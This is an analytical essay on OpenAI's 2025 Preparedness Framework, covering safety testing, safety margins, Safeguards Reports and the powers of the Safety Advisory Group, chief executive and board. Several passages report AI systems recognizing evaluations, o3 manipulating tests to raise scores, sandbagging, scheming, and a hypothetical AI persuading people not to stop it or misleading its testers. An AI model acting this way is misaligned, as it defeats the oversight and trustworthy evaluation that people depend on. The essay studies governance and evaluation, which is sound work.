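On 11 April 2025, four days before OpenAI published the new framework, the Financial Times reported that the company had sharply cut the time it allowed for safety testing. The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter, according to Investing.com's summary, *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). OpenAI had given testers six months for GPT-4 but only days for newer models such as o3. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* added that some had less than a week, and quoted a current tester who called the change reckless.

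The Financial Times also reported that OpenAI sometimes tested earlier checkpoints of its models, then kept developing the models before release. A former technical employee called this bad practice. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports OpenAI's reply that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models and that automation had made its tests more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

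Part of this defense is reasonable. OpenAI had to develop many of its tests from scratch for GPT-4, and by 2025 it could rerun existing ones, so the drop in testing time from six months to days probably overstates the loss of scrutiny. Computers are also better suited than people to grading thousands of answers.

Automation saves much less time on elicitation, which often depends on people noticing why a model failed and trying something else. METR, an outside evaluator, said it had tested o3 in a relatively short time and only with simple scaffolds, and that more elicitation effort could probably raise the scores, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. Mowshowitz argued in *OpenAI #13* that nobody can test a new model properly in days because people need time to think, probe it and build tools.

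Testing an earlier checkpoint instead of the released model is a separate problem, which automation could largely solve. The American and British AI safety institutes tested an early version of o1 and warned that an updated version might give different results (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). OpenAI may well be right that its late checkpoints differ little from the released models. It could confirm this by rerunning the automated tests on the final version, as it had done for most of o3-mini's tests. In the 2025 framework, OpenAI refers to testing the "deployment candidate model" but doesn't promise to repeat the tests if that candidate changes.

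### The case for a safety margin

Mowshowitz accepts that OpenAI has to automate much of its testing, but he calls it "super unwise" to rely on automated tests alone when a model is anywhere near the borderline. If there is any doubt, he wants OpenAI to make generous use of deep dives as well. The 30% error rate in the invented example supports this view, as does SecureBio's work on ChatGPT agent, which revealed an advantage that most of the question sets had not.

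OpenAI describes its evaluation results as lower bounds on what a model can do. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Stein-Perlman argues that to decide a model is safe without special safeguards, OpenAI needs an upper bound, an estimate of the most the model might be able to do. He suggests adding a safety buffer to the measured score, based on a conservative estimate of what better elicitation and better tests would find.

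Suppose a model scores 52 on a hypothetical test with a threshold of 60, and the testers think a skilled attacker with more time could add up to 10 points. The upper estimate is 62, so OpenAI should treat the model as High even though its score was below the threshold. This 10-point margin only allows for weaknesses in the test, so OpenAI would need a larger one if it also planned to release further updates without testing them.

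Stein-Perlman also says that OpenAI has rushed evaluations in the past to finish them before a release without delaying it. He thinks delays are costly and usually unnecessary, so he would rather OpenAI keep a margin and finish some of the testing after release. This seems sensible for a small update to a model that testers have recently studied in depth. It's riskier for a new kind of model, because nobody yet knows how large the margin should be, and OpenAI can't withdraw the weights if it has published them.

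If the margin is too wide, OpenAI may restrict biology answers for students and researchers who would have used them well. The right width depends on what future elicitation methods will achieve, which is partly guesswork. But OpenAI would also be guessing if it used no margin, because treating a measured score as the model's full ability in effect assumes that better elicitation would add nothing.

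OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High without proof, which is roughly what a margin would have required. The *GPT-5 System Card* explains that OpenAI made the same choice a few weeks later for the main reasoning model in GPT-5. Once OpenAI applies High safeguards, whether a biology score is slightly above or below the High line no longer matters much. This answers both critics well for that threshold.

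The precaution isn't a general answer, because OpenAI made these decisions case by case, and the 2025 framework would also have allowed it to wait for stronger evidence. The precaution also doesn't extend to other categories. OpenAI judged ChatGPT agent to be below High for cybersecurity mainly because it performed about as well as o3, and that comparison is only as reliable as the earlier judgment about o3.

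Precaution would also be much more disruptive at the Critical threshold, because treating a model as Critical under the 2025 framework means halting further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI would have a strong reason to demand firmer evidence first. Yet the framework lets the SAG decide when to order a deep dive for a model that may be close to Critical.

### Saturated tests and models that recognize them

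A test is saturated when most models do so well that their scores no longer distinguish them. In April 2025, OpenAI said that one of the biology tests it gave o3 was "reaching saturation". On the virology questions, even the much older GPT-4o scored above the human average. OpenAI still used the virology questions in 2026, along with the tests on protocols and tacit knowledge, to assess the model described in *GPT-5.5 Instant*.

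Keeping an old test has some value because a sudden drop in scores might reveal a fault in the testing. But a saturated test can't show that a model is below High, and it gives little information about Critical. Most of the question sets for ChatGPT agent tested knowledge of existing methods, not the new threats or full automation that define Critical for biology. The evaluation that directly tested the design of new threats relied on human experts, so it is hard to repeat for every update.

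When OpenAI replaces a saturated test, the new scores can't be compared with the old ones. OpenAI changed its set of hacking challenges between o3 and ChatGPT agent, and models scored roughly 30–50% lower on the new set, so it retested o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Update* similarly says that readers should generally not compare disallowed-content scores across system cards. To measure the total gain from a series of updates, OpenAI therefore has to keep older models available and retest them whenever it changes a test.

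Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test. Researchers found in 2025 that some frontier models occasionally remark in their reasoning that they are probably being evaluated. These remarks don't prove that the models change their answers, but a model that did could make an automated score meaningless. Standardized questions may be especially easy to recognize. Models might also inflate their scores. METR reported that o3 tended to manipulate tests to get a better score.

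OpenAI calls deliberate or strategic underperformance "sandbagging" and made it a Research Category, an area that it studies but does not assess for every covered release. It suggested responding to sandbagging by finding an elicitation method that overcomes it or by using a "conservative upper bound" on what the model would have scored without it. The upper bound is very close to the margin that Stein-Perlman wanted for all results, but OpenAI would first have to suspect that a model was sandbagging. According to *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, OpenAI had tested earlier models for scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of their own goals, but apparently did not test ChatGPT agent for it.

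## New reports and the Safety Advisory Group's decisions

The 2025 framework introduced the Capabilities Report and the Safeguards Report, which OpenAI noted are similar to Anthropic's reports. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) reviews both reports and advises OpenAI's leadership, which makes the final decision.

### When OpenAI writes each report

OpenAI writes a Capabilities Report for every covered model, even if all the scores are low. Each report describes one deployment and has no schedule for revisions. OpenAI was supposed to keep the old Scorecard up to date, although it described the report as just a new name for the Scorecard when it announced the new framework. OpenAI also dropped the monthly report to the SAG, the company's leadership and the board, so an update that falls outside the framework may now produce no Preparedness paperwork.

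A Safeguards Report is necessary once a model has reached a threshold and OpenAI has not yet assessed safeguards for the deployment in question.

| Update | Capabilities Report | Safeguards Report |
|---|---|---|
| Not covered by the framework | No | No |
| Covered, below High in every category | Yes | No |
| Covered, High, no suitable safeguards assessed yet | Yes | Yes, before deployment |
| Covered, High, existing safeguards still suitable | Yes | The earlier one may be enough |
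| Covered, Critical | Yes | Yes, during development |

OpenAI promised to start work on safeguards as soon as a system seems likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for the SAG's formal finding. This is sensible because safeguards can take much longer to prepare than automated tests take to run. A company that waited for a high score would have to delay the release or rush the safeguards. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further in September 2026, arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

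### What a Safeguards Report contains

OpenAI requires four things in the report:

- the ways in which the deployment could lead to severe harm, each matched to safeguards and security controls
- details of how well those safeguards work
- an assessment of the risk of severe harm that remains
- any notable limitations of this information

For each safeguard, staff choose a measure of how well it works and a score it must reach. For example, a novice might try to trick the model into explaining how to grow a known pathogen, and the safeguards might be refusal training and a monitor that flags suspicious conversations. OpenAI could test the refusals by measuring how much effort expert testers need to get around them, and the monitoring by measuring how quickly the company fixes a newly discovered jailbreak. OpenAI offers such tests only as illustrations. It did not publish required scores or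 a number for how small the remaining risk must be.

OpenAI treats harm by malicious users separately from harm by a misaligned model. It can argue that malicious users won't get dangerous help, that it will catch them in time, or that it gives access only to people it trusts. For a misaligned model, it can argue, for example, that the model can't carry out long tasks alone or that other systems will stop it. OpenAI lists a separate "misalignment" Safeguards Report as a potential requirement for High and Critical models, under its research on models that act for long periods without human direction.

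The Safeguards Report is more demanding than the method it replaced. In 2023, OpenAI planned to judge safeguards by rerunning its capability tests on the model with the safeguards in place, an approach it later called "flawed". A model that refuses every question on a biology test scores zero, even if a well-known jailbreak would get it to answer them all. A Safeguards Report should include attempts to find such jailbreaks.

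### Reusing safeguards for an update

OpenAI expects to reuse many safeguards from one deployment to the next, which makes the framework practical for a company that releases something every couple of weeks. An update that the framework covers gets a new Capabilities Report, but it can still rely on safeguards that OpenAI developed earlier.

It is unclear whether the covered update also needs a new Safeguards Report. OpenAI says the report should discuss the risks of "the given deployment", which suggests that a new one is needed, even if much of it repeats the old one. But the SAG recommends assessing safeguards only if OpenAI has not already done so, and the SAG could read this condition as permission to accept the earlier report.

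Reuse ends when an earlier report is "no longer reasonably applicable". OpenAI used this phrase about changes in deployment conditions, but it is also a good test for a retrained model. The answer may differ for each safeguard:

| Safeguard | Possible evidence that it works | What could make old evidence unreliable |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Expert testers rarely get around them | Further training of the model |
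| Monitoring | It catches most harmful use quickly | New features, new kinds of output or many more users |
| Access for trusted users only | Identity checks and records of abuse | Opening the model to a wider group |
| Security controls | Outside audits and attempted break-ins | Storing the model on new systems |

The combined effect of the safeguards also matters. Suppose a model refuses 99% of dangerous requests, and a monitor blocks 95% of the dangerous answers it does give. One dangerous request in 2,000 then succeeds. If an update lowers the refusal rate to 97% and the monitor works as well as before, three in 2,000 succeed, which is triple the earlier rate. A check that the old safeguards were still switched on would miss this increase, but a short new report with a fresh estimate of the remaining risk would show it.

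New evidence can also end reuse, even if the model has not been updated. If OpenAI finds reasonable evidence that its safeguards are not working as expected, it promises to check the evidence and review whether the safeguards are still sufficient.

### What OpenAI keeps internal and what it publishes

Both reports are internal documents. OpenAI promises to keep records of the reports the SAG receives and of its decisions and reasoning. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the SAG's recommendation, with limits for very sensitive information. In the 2023 framework, OpenAI planned to make the reports and decisions themselves visible within the company, with redactions where needed.

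OpenAI promises to publish information only for "major deployments". For these, it will describe the scope of its tests, the evaluations in each Tracked Category, its reasons for deploying the model and any other decisive context. If the model is beyond a High threshold, it will also describe the safeguards. It can summarize or redact this information to protect safety or its intellectual property. In practice, the public version is usually a system card.

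OpenAI did not define "major", so it may publish nothing about some covered deployments. These could include an agent that only OpenAI's own staff use, or an incremental update with an unexpected jump in ability, if OpenAI considers the release too small to count as major. In its announcement, OpenAI made a broader promise to continue publishing its findings "with each frontier model release". That would apply to new frontier models, but not to most updates.

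Outsiders therefore can't tell much from the absence of a system card. OpenAI may have judged that the framework did not cover the update, or it may have tested the update, written a Capabilities Report and decided that the deployment was not major.

Even so, the 2025 promise was an improvement. The 2023 framework contained no general commitment to publish results, and Mowshowitz said at the time that he would have liked one.

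### How an update goes through the SAG

In a hypothetical example of the process, a model is High for biology and has a Safeguards Report for that risk, but is below High for cybersecurity. OpenAI trains it further on programming tasks and wants to release the new version in two weeks. Most of the team considers the update routine, but one engineer points out that the new version is much better at finding bugs.

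The team can't agree whether the framework covers the update, so it asks the Safety Advisory Group (SAG). Suppose the SAG rules that it does, because better bug-finding could plausibly bring the model to High capability in cybersecurity. Staff then run the automated tests and submit a Capabilities Report. The SAG can then decide whether the model has reached a threshold or ask for a deep dive.

The hacking score is slightly above the indicative threshold, so the SAG asks for a deep dive. After a week, outside specialists conclude that the model can automate attacks on reasonably well-defended networks. The SAG decides that the model is High for cybersecurity. The report on biological risks doesn't cover cybersecurity, so OpenAI needs to write a new Safeguards Report.

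In judging the safeguards, the SAG considers how capable the model is, what harm it could lead to and how well the safeguards work. It also considers how much risk already exists because other developers have released similar models. It then has three options:

- If it is confident that the safeguards reduce the risk enough, it can recommend deployment.
- It can ask for more tests of the safeguards.
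- It can find the safeguards insufficient and recommend better ones, or different conditions for the release.

If the monitors miss too many attacks, the SAG might recommend releasing the update only to vetted security professionals until OpenAI has improved the monitors. The chief executive, or someone they have chosen, then makes the final decision. That person can accept the recommendation, or reject it and release the update to everyone.

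A limited release of this kind fits OpenAI's instruction that the SAG should strive to make its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk of severe harm. OpenAI gave a similar instruction in 2023, but added that pausing deployment or development might be necessary as a last resort, which it left out in 2025. The SAG's options when reviewing safeguards also don't include simply advising against a release, although finding the safeguards insufficient has much the same effect until OpenAI fixes the problem.

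The instruction is reasonable for ordinary updates. If a monitor can remove the danger, OpenAI has little reason to withhold the whole model from millions of users. The instruction is less helpful when the SAG doesn't know which measure would work, because a request for an open-ended delay is untargeted and disruptive.

OpenAI also has a fast track for urgent reviews in the rare cases when a severe risk develops quickly, such as when a discovery changes the company's understanding of a model's safety. The SAG's chair is then supposed to coordinate an immediate response with leadership. The fast track isn't meant to speed up releases, but OpenAI set no minimum time for ordinary reviews. If a team submits a report the day before a planned launch, nothing in the framework entitles the SAG to more time.

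### Who serves on the SAG

OpenAI describes the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) as an internal group of leaders from different parts of the company. OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or a delegate, appoints members to one-year terms and can reappoint them. Leadership also appoints the chair, a role OpenAI expects to rotate. The chair makes any final decisions needed for the group, so the chair can apparently overrule most of the members. OpenAI did not set a minimum number of members or require a vote.

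These terms make the members dependent on the chief executive they advise. A member who often recommends delays may lose the seat within a year, although a chief executive who wants good advice could reappoint that member for this reason. Mowshowitz suggested in 2023 that the SAG should have some external members, though insiders know the models and the company's systems better than outsiders would. OpenAI instead allows the group to seek independent expert opinions when it wants them.

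In 2023, OpenAI planned to consult the board about appointments to the SAG. The 2025 framework doesn't mention this, and it no longer names a Preparedness team, which could request the fast track under the old rules. Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026) describes a later dispute over whether OpenAI had disbanded that team.

### What the chief executive can do

Leadership makes all final decisions, including whether to accept any remaining risk. It is also responsible for providing the resources to carry out the framework. If the SAG recommends a better monitor, for example, leadership has to fund it. The SAG also reviews changes to the framework, and leadership decides whether to approve them.

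OpenAI adds that leadership can make decisions without the SAG's participation because the group does not have the ability to "filibuster". The clause is clearly meant in part to prevent the SAG from blocking a release by never finishing its review. But the wording also allows leadership to decide without consulting the SAG at all, even though the group is supposed to review every covered deployment.

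OpenAI had already used almost the same wording for the clause in December 2023, as Mowshowitz pointed out when he criticized the 2025 revision. The chair's final say and the chief executive's role as the default decision-maker also date from 2023, and OpenAI didn't loosen any of these rules in 2025.

*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) examined what the framework allows, encourages, requests or demands of the people who use it. The paper concluded that the framework allows the chief executive to bypass the SAG or reject its advice, and only requests accountability to the board. This reading of the chief executive's powers is correct, though part of the argument would apply to almost any voluntary policy. For example, the paper emphasizes that the framework is only a PDF file, but no company document can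 physically stop an executive from ignoring it.

They also wrote that the chief executive, Sam Altman, helped lead the board committee that oversees his decisions. This was out of date, because Altman had left the committee in September 2024 (Fortune, 2024).

### What the board and its committee can do

Under the 2025 framework, the Safety and Security Committee can see how the process works, review decisions, and require reports and information from leadership. The power to reverse a decision or order a different course of action belongs to the full board.

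The 2025 arrangement is weaker than the 2023 one in one practical respect. In 2023, OpenAI promised to give the board the appropriate documents "without needing to proactively ask", and to send it each case that the SAG passed to leadership. The committee can still demand any document, but first it has to know that there is something to ask about. That is easy for a major new model but much harder for the fifth update to an old one, especially if staff decided that the framework didn't cover the update.

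In other respects, the committee has more power than the framework suggests. When Altman left the committee in 2024, it gained the authority to delay launches until OpenAI had dealt with the committee's safety concerns, according to Fortune. Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair.

OpenAI confirmed and extended these powers in October 2025, when it turned its business into a public benefit corporation controlled by its nonprofit. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) records the conditions under which the state agreed not to object. The committee belongs to the nonprofit and has an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. It can require protective measures and halt a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it. In these decisions, its members must consider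 only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The committee's chair may not be a director of the company but can attend its board meetings.

So the committee could stop the hypothetical update even if it had tested below High and both the SAG and the chief executive wanted to release it. Not For Private Gain (2026), a critique by lawyers who follow OpenAI's restructuring, points out that OpenAI never added this power to the framework.

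Not For Private Gain quotes Kolter's testimony at a May 2026 trial that the committee had twice formally requested a delay of models. He said that its questions and requests for data had also led to delays on many other occasions, and that the company had not resisted. This is good evidence that the committee is more than a formality, but his account doesn't specify which models were involved or what the concerns were.

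The committee's capacity is less certain. The same critique found no public evidence that it has its own staff, and its members are part-time. All the nonprofit's directors except Kolter were also directors of the company, where they have to consider its commercial interests on most other matters. The OpenAI Foundation, as the nonprofit is now called, improved this somewhat in September 2026 by appointing Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher with government experience, to its board and the committee, though he has no vote on the company's board.

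Nathan Calvin, who is general counsel of the policy group Encode and later co-wrote the critique, told Fortune (2025) that some of the commitments could be "a really big deal" if the directors took them seriously. Otherwise, he thought, they might have little to do with what actually happened. A few part-time directors can closely examine a handful of major launches but probably not dozens of updates a year, so they have to rely on OpenAI's staff to tell them which updates matter.

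### Who decides that little has changed

Reuse helps OpenAI keep up with frequent updates more than any other part of the design. If a new version has the same abilities, users and protections as the old one, a second full review would take time that experts could spend on a more dangerous model. Repeated reviews of nearly identical updates might also lead the SAG to approve reports without reading them carefully.

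But OpenAI, which wants to release the update, also judges whether it is similar enough to the last one. This can cause problems even when everyone involved is honest. A team with a launch date has usually spent weeks on an update and believes it understands what changed. If the team is confident that the framework doesn't apply, it has no reason to consider the case ambiguous and refer it to the Safety Advisory Group.

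OpenAI promises to document the reports that reach the SAG and the SAG's decisions, but it makes no such promise about updates that staff exempt on their own. The board committee should therefore have a record to examine if the SAG makes a wrong decision, but it may have none if staff wrongly decide not to involve the SAG.

As one check, any employee can report a possible violation of the framework, and OpenAI promises to investigate. In the invented example, the engineer who noticed that the model had become better at finding bugs could file a report if the team ignored the concern. That would work only if the engineer knew the update had skipped a review and thought this worth reporting.

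In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organizations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, would evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. They could test whether an old safeguard still works on a new version. These tests would be most useful for checking reused safeguards if the organizations could also choose which updates to examine, including some that OpenAI had exempted.

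A simple log would also help. For every update, staff could write a few lines on what had changed, which earlier reports they relied on and why those reports still applied. The SAG or the board committee could then check a random sample. Most entries would take minutes to write, and the committee could find out about decisions it currently has no reason to ask about.

### Several vetoes or one decision-maker

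In 2023, Mowshowitz argued that the Preparedness team, the SAG, leadership and the board should each be able to stop a risky deployment, or stop development from continuing past a checkpoint. He objected that OpenAI treated decisions to proceed and to halt the same way, although a wrong decision to proceed could do far more damage. He also wanted each group to have a "big red button" to halt things in an emergency until everyone had time to think.

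His example was the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart after launch in 1986, killing its crew. Engineers had advised against the launch but could not veto it, and the managers who decided were under pressure to go ahead. The SAG can likewise warn leadership but can't stop it. Mowshowitz repeated his proposal in 2025 and summarized OpenAI's rules as "It's Sam Altman's call." He doubted that the board's power to reverse a decision would help much, since the previous board had fired Altman in November 2023 and he was back within days.

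The main argument for a single decision-maker is that everyone knows who is responsible. In 2023, OpenAI named a final decision-maker as one of the aims of its structure. If four groups each hold a veto, each may examine a release less carefully because it expects the others to catch mistakes. One person can also settle disagreements quickly and has the authority to move staff and money to a safeguard that needs them.

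Giving more reviewers a veto stops more dangerous releases but also blocks more safe ones. As a rough illustration, suppose each reviewer would miss a dangerous release 20% of the time and wrongly block a safe one 5% of the time, and that their errors are independent. Adding three more reviewers with vetoes to a single reviewer would cut the share of dangerous releases let through from 20% to 0.16%, but raise the share of safe releases blocked from 5% to about 18.5%. A company with 30 safe releases a year would have five or six wrongly blocked instead of one or two.

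The four groups' errors would not really be independent, because all four would rely largely on the same Capabilities Report. If a poor test made a dangerous model look harmless, they could all miss the problem. Extra vetoes protect much better against a leader who ignores a clear warning than against tests that fail to detect a danger.

A SAG veto would also be only as independent as the group's members. As long as the chief executive appoints them each year, giving them more power might encourage the chief executive to choose people unlikely to use it. Before the SAG received a veto, its members would need longer terms and the board would need a role in appointing them.

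Mowshowitz would leave reasonable decisions to leadership and accepts that people can disagree with a decision without vetoing it. Most updates would never provoke a veto, which answers much of the concern about slowing releases. A veto would also do little harm in the cases that matter most. Delaying an update usually means that customers use the previous version for a few more weeks, whereas OpenAI may be unable to undo the harm from a dangerous release.

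Since 2024, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has been able to halt a release against the chief executive's wishes. It is the most independent of OpenAI's internal checks, but it may not hear about a problem in time. OpenAI could fix much of this by automatically notifying the committee whenever leadership rejects the Safety Advisory Group's advice or decides without it, and by holding the release until the committee replies. The chief executive would still decide in every other case.

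## What critics said the revision loosened

OpenAI left the chief executive's powers almost unchanged in the 2025 framework. Most criticism in April 2025 was about which tests OpenAI still promised to run, who would check them and which dangers they covered. The table compares the provisions that matter most for frequent updates and shows which changes OpenAI listed in the framework's change log.

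| Provision | 2023 framework | 2025 framework | In the change log? |
|---|---|---|---|
| When to retest | As often as needed, including whenever effective compute more than doubles | When a release has a plausible chance of reaching a threshold whose risks no Safeguards Report addresses | No |
| Test models fine-tuned for misuse | For each kind of misuse | Depends on the access attackers would have, for example if OpenAI releases the weights | No, only "more detail" on elicitation |
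| Regular reports | Monthly, to the SAG, leadership and the board | A Capabilities Report for each covered deployment, to the SAG | The new reports, but not the end of the monthly one |
| Outside audits | Independent auditors check the results, as often as the SAG decides | Outside testing if OpenAI deems it warranted | No |
| Safety drills | At least yearly, as a recommended minimum | None | Yes |
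| Highest level OpenAI may deploy | Medium, after safeguards | No fixed ceiling if safeguards are sufficient, though OpenAI had not yet specified any for Critical | Partly: OpenAI listed the removal of "medium" but not its role as the ceiling |

OpenAI called the log's twelve entries "key changes", so it did not claim the list was complete, and Mowshowitz warned readers not to rely on it. But the items it omitted, which include the compute trigger, the fine-tuned test models, the monthly report and the audits, were all fairly specific promises that a board member or an outsider could have asked about.

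OpenAI said it ended the drills because it preferred to red-team its safeguards continuously. In 2023, it had wanted drills to build "muscle memory" for emergencies and to test how staff would respond under commercial pressure. Red-teaming can reveal attacks that a monitor misses, but not whether anyone knows who is allowed to withdraw a faulty update outside working hours.

### Test models trained for misuse

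Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote on X that the company was "quietly reducing its safety commitments". According to Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, he objected that OpenAI no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models.

Adler meant test versions that OpenAI would deliberately train to be good at a dangerous task, measure and never release. These differ from fine-tuned products, such as a version of a model that OpenAI has trained further to write better code, which footnote 6 of the 2025 framework covers. He had argued for such test versions before the revision, in *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*. At that time OpenAI was the only company that had promised to test this way, and he called its vision "truly laudable".

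OpenAI still promises to test a version that almost never refuses, but that doesn't replace what Adler wanted. In a hypothetical example, a model scores 35 on a biology test because it refuses many of the questions. That version scores 52, and after further training on a few thousand worked laboratory problems, it scores 63. If the indicative threshold is 60, only the last score shows that the model could reach High.

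The best defense of the change is that most attackers couldn't do this training. OpenAI matches its tests to the access it expects attackers to have, so it should still fine-tune a test version if it plans to release the weights or let customers fine-tune the model. If people can only use the model through ChatGPT, attackers may be unable to produce the version that scored 63 unless someone steals the weights.

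But OpenAI itself keeps training its models after release. A test version trained heavily on biology gives an early indication of what the next few updates might be able to do, which a company needs if it wants to release some of them without a full assessment. Losing that information matters more when updates are frequent. A commenter on Adler's post, whose team had helped start this kind of testing in 2022, recalled warning colleagues that the effort would be "worse than useless" if fine-tuning never became an important part of it.

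OpenAI probably had not kept the old promise. Stein-Perlman wrote that the company "ignored" it. Adler had reviewed OpenAI's public reports and found limited evidence that it was following through. His wording is safer, since public reports can't rule out unpublished tests. In later posts, which Euronews quoted in *OpenAI says it could ‘adjust’ AI model safeguards* (2025), he accepted that people could disagree about whether such tests were necessary. He also thought it better to drop a commitment than to keep it and not follow it, but he wanted OpenAI to be clearer that it had backed off.

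OpenAI could have met that modest request with one more entry in the change log. Requiring the tests for every update is harder to defend, because OpenAI would have to train a separate version of the model for each kind of misuse every couple of weeks. A reasonable compromise would be to train these versions once for each major model and use the gain in score as a safety margin for its updates. In the example, fine-tuning added 11 points, so OpenAI could treat any update that scores 49 or more without refusals as possibly High.

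### From audits to optional outside tests

In its 2023 framework, OpenAI wrote that qualified, independent third parties would audit its evaluations and safeguards by either reproducing the results or reviewing the methods. Both hypothetical scenarios in that framework include an audit before OpenAI goes ahead, provided it can find competent auditors.

The 2025 version puts more conditions on outside testing. OpenAI will work with outside testers if it deems that a deployment warrants deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible". A similar rule applies to stress tests of safeguards, which OpenAI may seek in particular for models above a High threshold.

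Outside testing also differs from an audit, which checks whether OpenAI's own results are right. Outside testers usually produce new results on a different set of tasks, so they might never notice if OpenAI had made an error in grading a biology test. The 2025 framework does provide for regular third-party audits, but only of the security controls for High models.

Mowshowitz saw obvious ways for OpenAI to avoid outside testing under these rules. It could decide that testing wasn't warranted, or follow what he considered the recent pattern of giving outsiders very little time and then disregarding anything concerning they find. He pointed out that OpenAI's competitors also don't commit to seeking outside opinions.

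The 2023 promise was weaker than it looks because the SAG could set any interval between audits. OpenAI could have gone years without one and not clearly broken the promise. Stein-Perlman says that OpenAI ignored this commitment too, and calls the new text "weaker but more honest".

OpenAI did arrange something close to an audit of methods later in 2025, for its fine-tuning experiments on gpt-oss-120b. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations to OpenAI's researchers and the SAG. The review was useful but narrow, because OpenAI would consider only recommendations about dangerous capabilities and catastrophic risk that it could carry out within 14 business days using data it could obtain. The experiments also covered only biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, not self-improvement. A more independent auditor could have chosen what to examine and recommended a test that took three months.

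### The word "frontier"

Miranda Bogen, who directs the AI governance lab at the Center for Democracy & Technology, told Goldman and Kahn that the focus on "frontier" models was a problem because OpenAI and other companies had used technical definitions of the word as an excuse not to publish safety evaluations of powerful new models. Goldman and Kahn gave the example of GPT-4.1, which OpenAI had just released without a safety report on the grounds that it wasn't a frontier model.

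Her criticism is stronger on publishing results than on testing models. A model that isn't "frontier" can still fall under the 2025 framework's general test, but OpenAI promises to publish results only for major deployments and frontier models.

Using the word "frontier" in a safety policy creates another difficulty, because what counts as frontier changes every few months while OpenAI's High thresholds are mostly fixed. OpenAI measures help with biological weapons against the tools available in 2021, and help with AI research against its researchers' work in 2024. A cheap model that matches last year's best system may no longer be at the frontier, but it is as useful as that system to a novice trying to make a weapon.

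Bogen also said it would be troubling if companies gave risks a lower priority just as AI systems were "inching up" on them.

### Persuasion

Persuasion is the clearest example of what worried her. According to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025), OpenAI's recent models had already reached medium risk for persuasion when OpenAI removed it from the framework. OpenAI didn't even keep it as a Research Category. In 2023, OpenAI had taken persuasion seriously enough to use it for the first of the two invented scenarios, in which a newly trained model reaches high risk. A high-risk model could write content as persuasive as someone able to change a country's politics, and a critical-risk model could get almost anyone to act against their own interests.

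In 2025, OpenAI decided to track a capability only if its risk is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" (impossible with the tools of about 2021) and "instantaneous or irremediable". It said persuasion doesn't meet these criteria but didn't specify which one it fails. OpenAI now handles persuasion through its rules for how models should behave, its restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. OpenAI safety researcher Sandhini Agarwal told Axios the framework was for catastrophic risks and "not the be-all, end-all of safety at OpenAI".

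Several people whom Goldman and Kahn consulted disagreed with the removal. Courtney Radsch, a technology policy researcher, argued that persuasion could be extremely dangerous for children, people who know little about AI and people in authoritarian states. Oren Etzioni, whose organization TrueMedia offers tools against manipulated content, called the downgrade a mistake because language models were becoming more persuasive. An AI safety researcher who asked to remain anonymous defended OpenAI. He said persuasion is hard to evaluate before release and more ambiguous than help with a weapon or a cyberattack, so terms of service are a reasonable way to handle it. Persuasion can also do good. Researchers at Cornell and MIT found that conversations with a chatbot led people to question conspiracy theories.

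Stein-Perlman agreed with the removal of persuasion, though he was still somewhat worried about manipulation and deception. Mowshowitz made the best argument against it. He accepted that other teams and society at large should deal with persuasion at the medium level. But he thought only the criterion that harm be instantaneous or irremediable could exclude persuasion, and that harm from a very persuasive AI could be irremediable because the AI could persuade people not to stop it. It could also convince its testers that it wasn't especially persuasive.

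This argument works for the highest levels of persuasion, which no OpenAI model had been shown to reach. It supports keeping persuasion at least as a Research Category, so that OpenAI would continue to develop tests for it. Terms of service and investigations mostly work after people have started using a model, and a change of tone in a routine update could make the model more persuasive without making it better at biology or hacking. However, OpenAI's persuasion tests had sometimes needed human subjects, which made them slow to repeat.

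### Other changes to what OpenAI tracks

OpenAI also removed "unknown unknowns", a 2023 category for dangers not yet identified. Mowshowitz objected that the point was to plan for such dangers before they were identified. Stein-Perlman welcomed the removal because he thought the category had never made sense and OpenAI had ignored it. OpenAI also made a model's ability to survive and copy itself a Research Category, which Mowshowitz considered premature because that ability was developing so quickly.

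The thresholds became stricter in some ways and looser in others. In 2023, a model was critical for autonomy if it could do AI research entirely by itself, for example by finding and confirming a way to halve the compute needed for training. In 2025, the Critical threshold for self-improvement is a superhuman research agent, or progress at five times the 2024 speed for several months. Mowshowitz calculated that OpenAI would go through at least three generations of models, and probably four, before it could confirm that the faster pace had lasted long enough. He understood this test to be a backstop, but thought it would come far too late to be useful.

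He thought the biological and chemical thresholds had become stronger and more sensible, but OpenAI also narrowed them. A model used to reach High if it could help an expert develop a new threat. That ability now counts only at Critical, and only if the threat is highly dangerous. In cybersecurity, Critical became somewhat easier to reach, because a model now has to find flaws in many hardened critical systems rather than across all software.

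### Deploying High models

Goldman and Kahn reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing high-risk models, after previously refusing to release anything above medium risk. That comparison overstates the loosening, because the old limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards, whereas "High" now describes what a model can do before safeguards are added. Mowshowitz called the new wording "a rather large retreat" but concluded that it wasn't a functional change.

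The revision changed the evidence that OpenAI needs, because it no longer judges safeguards by rerunning its capability tests. Stein-Perlman considered that method "totally inadequate" and was pleased that OpenAI had dropped it. But he complained that the new standard, which requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, is so vague that it could apply to any level of danger.

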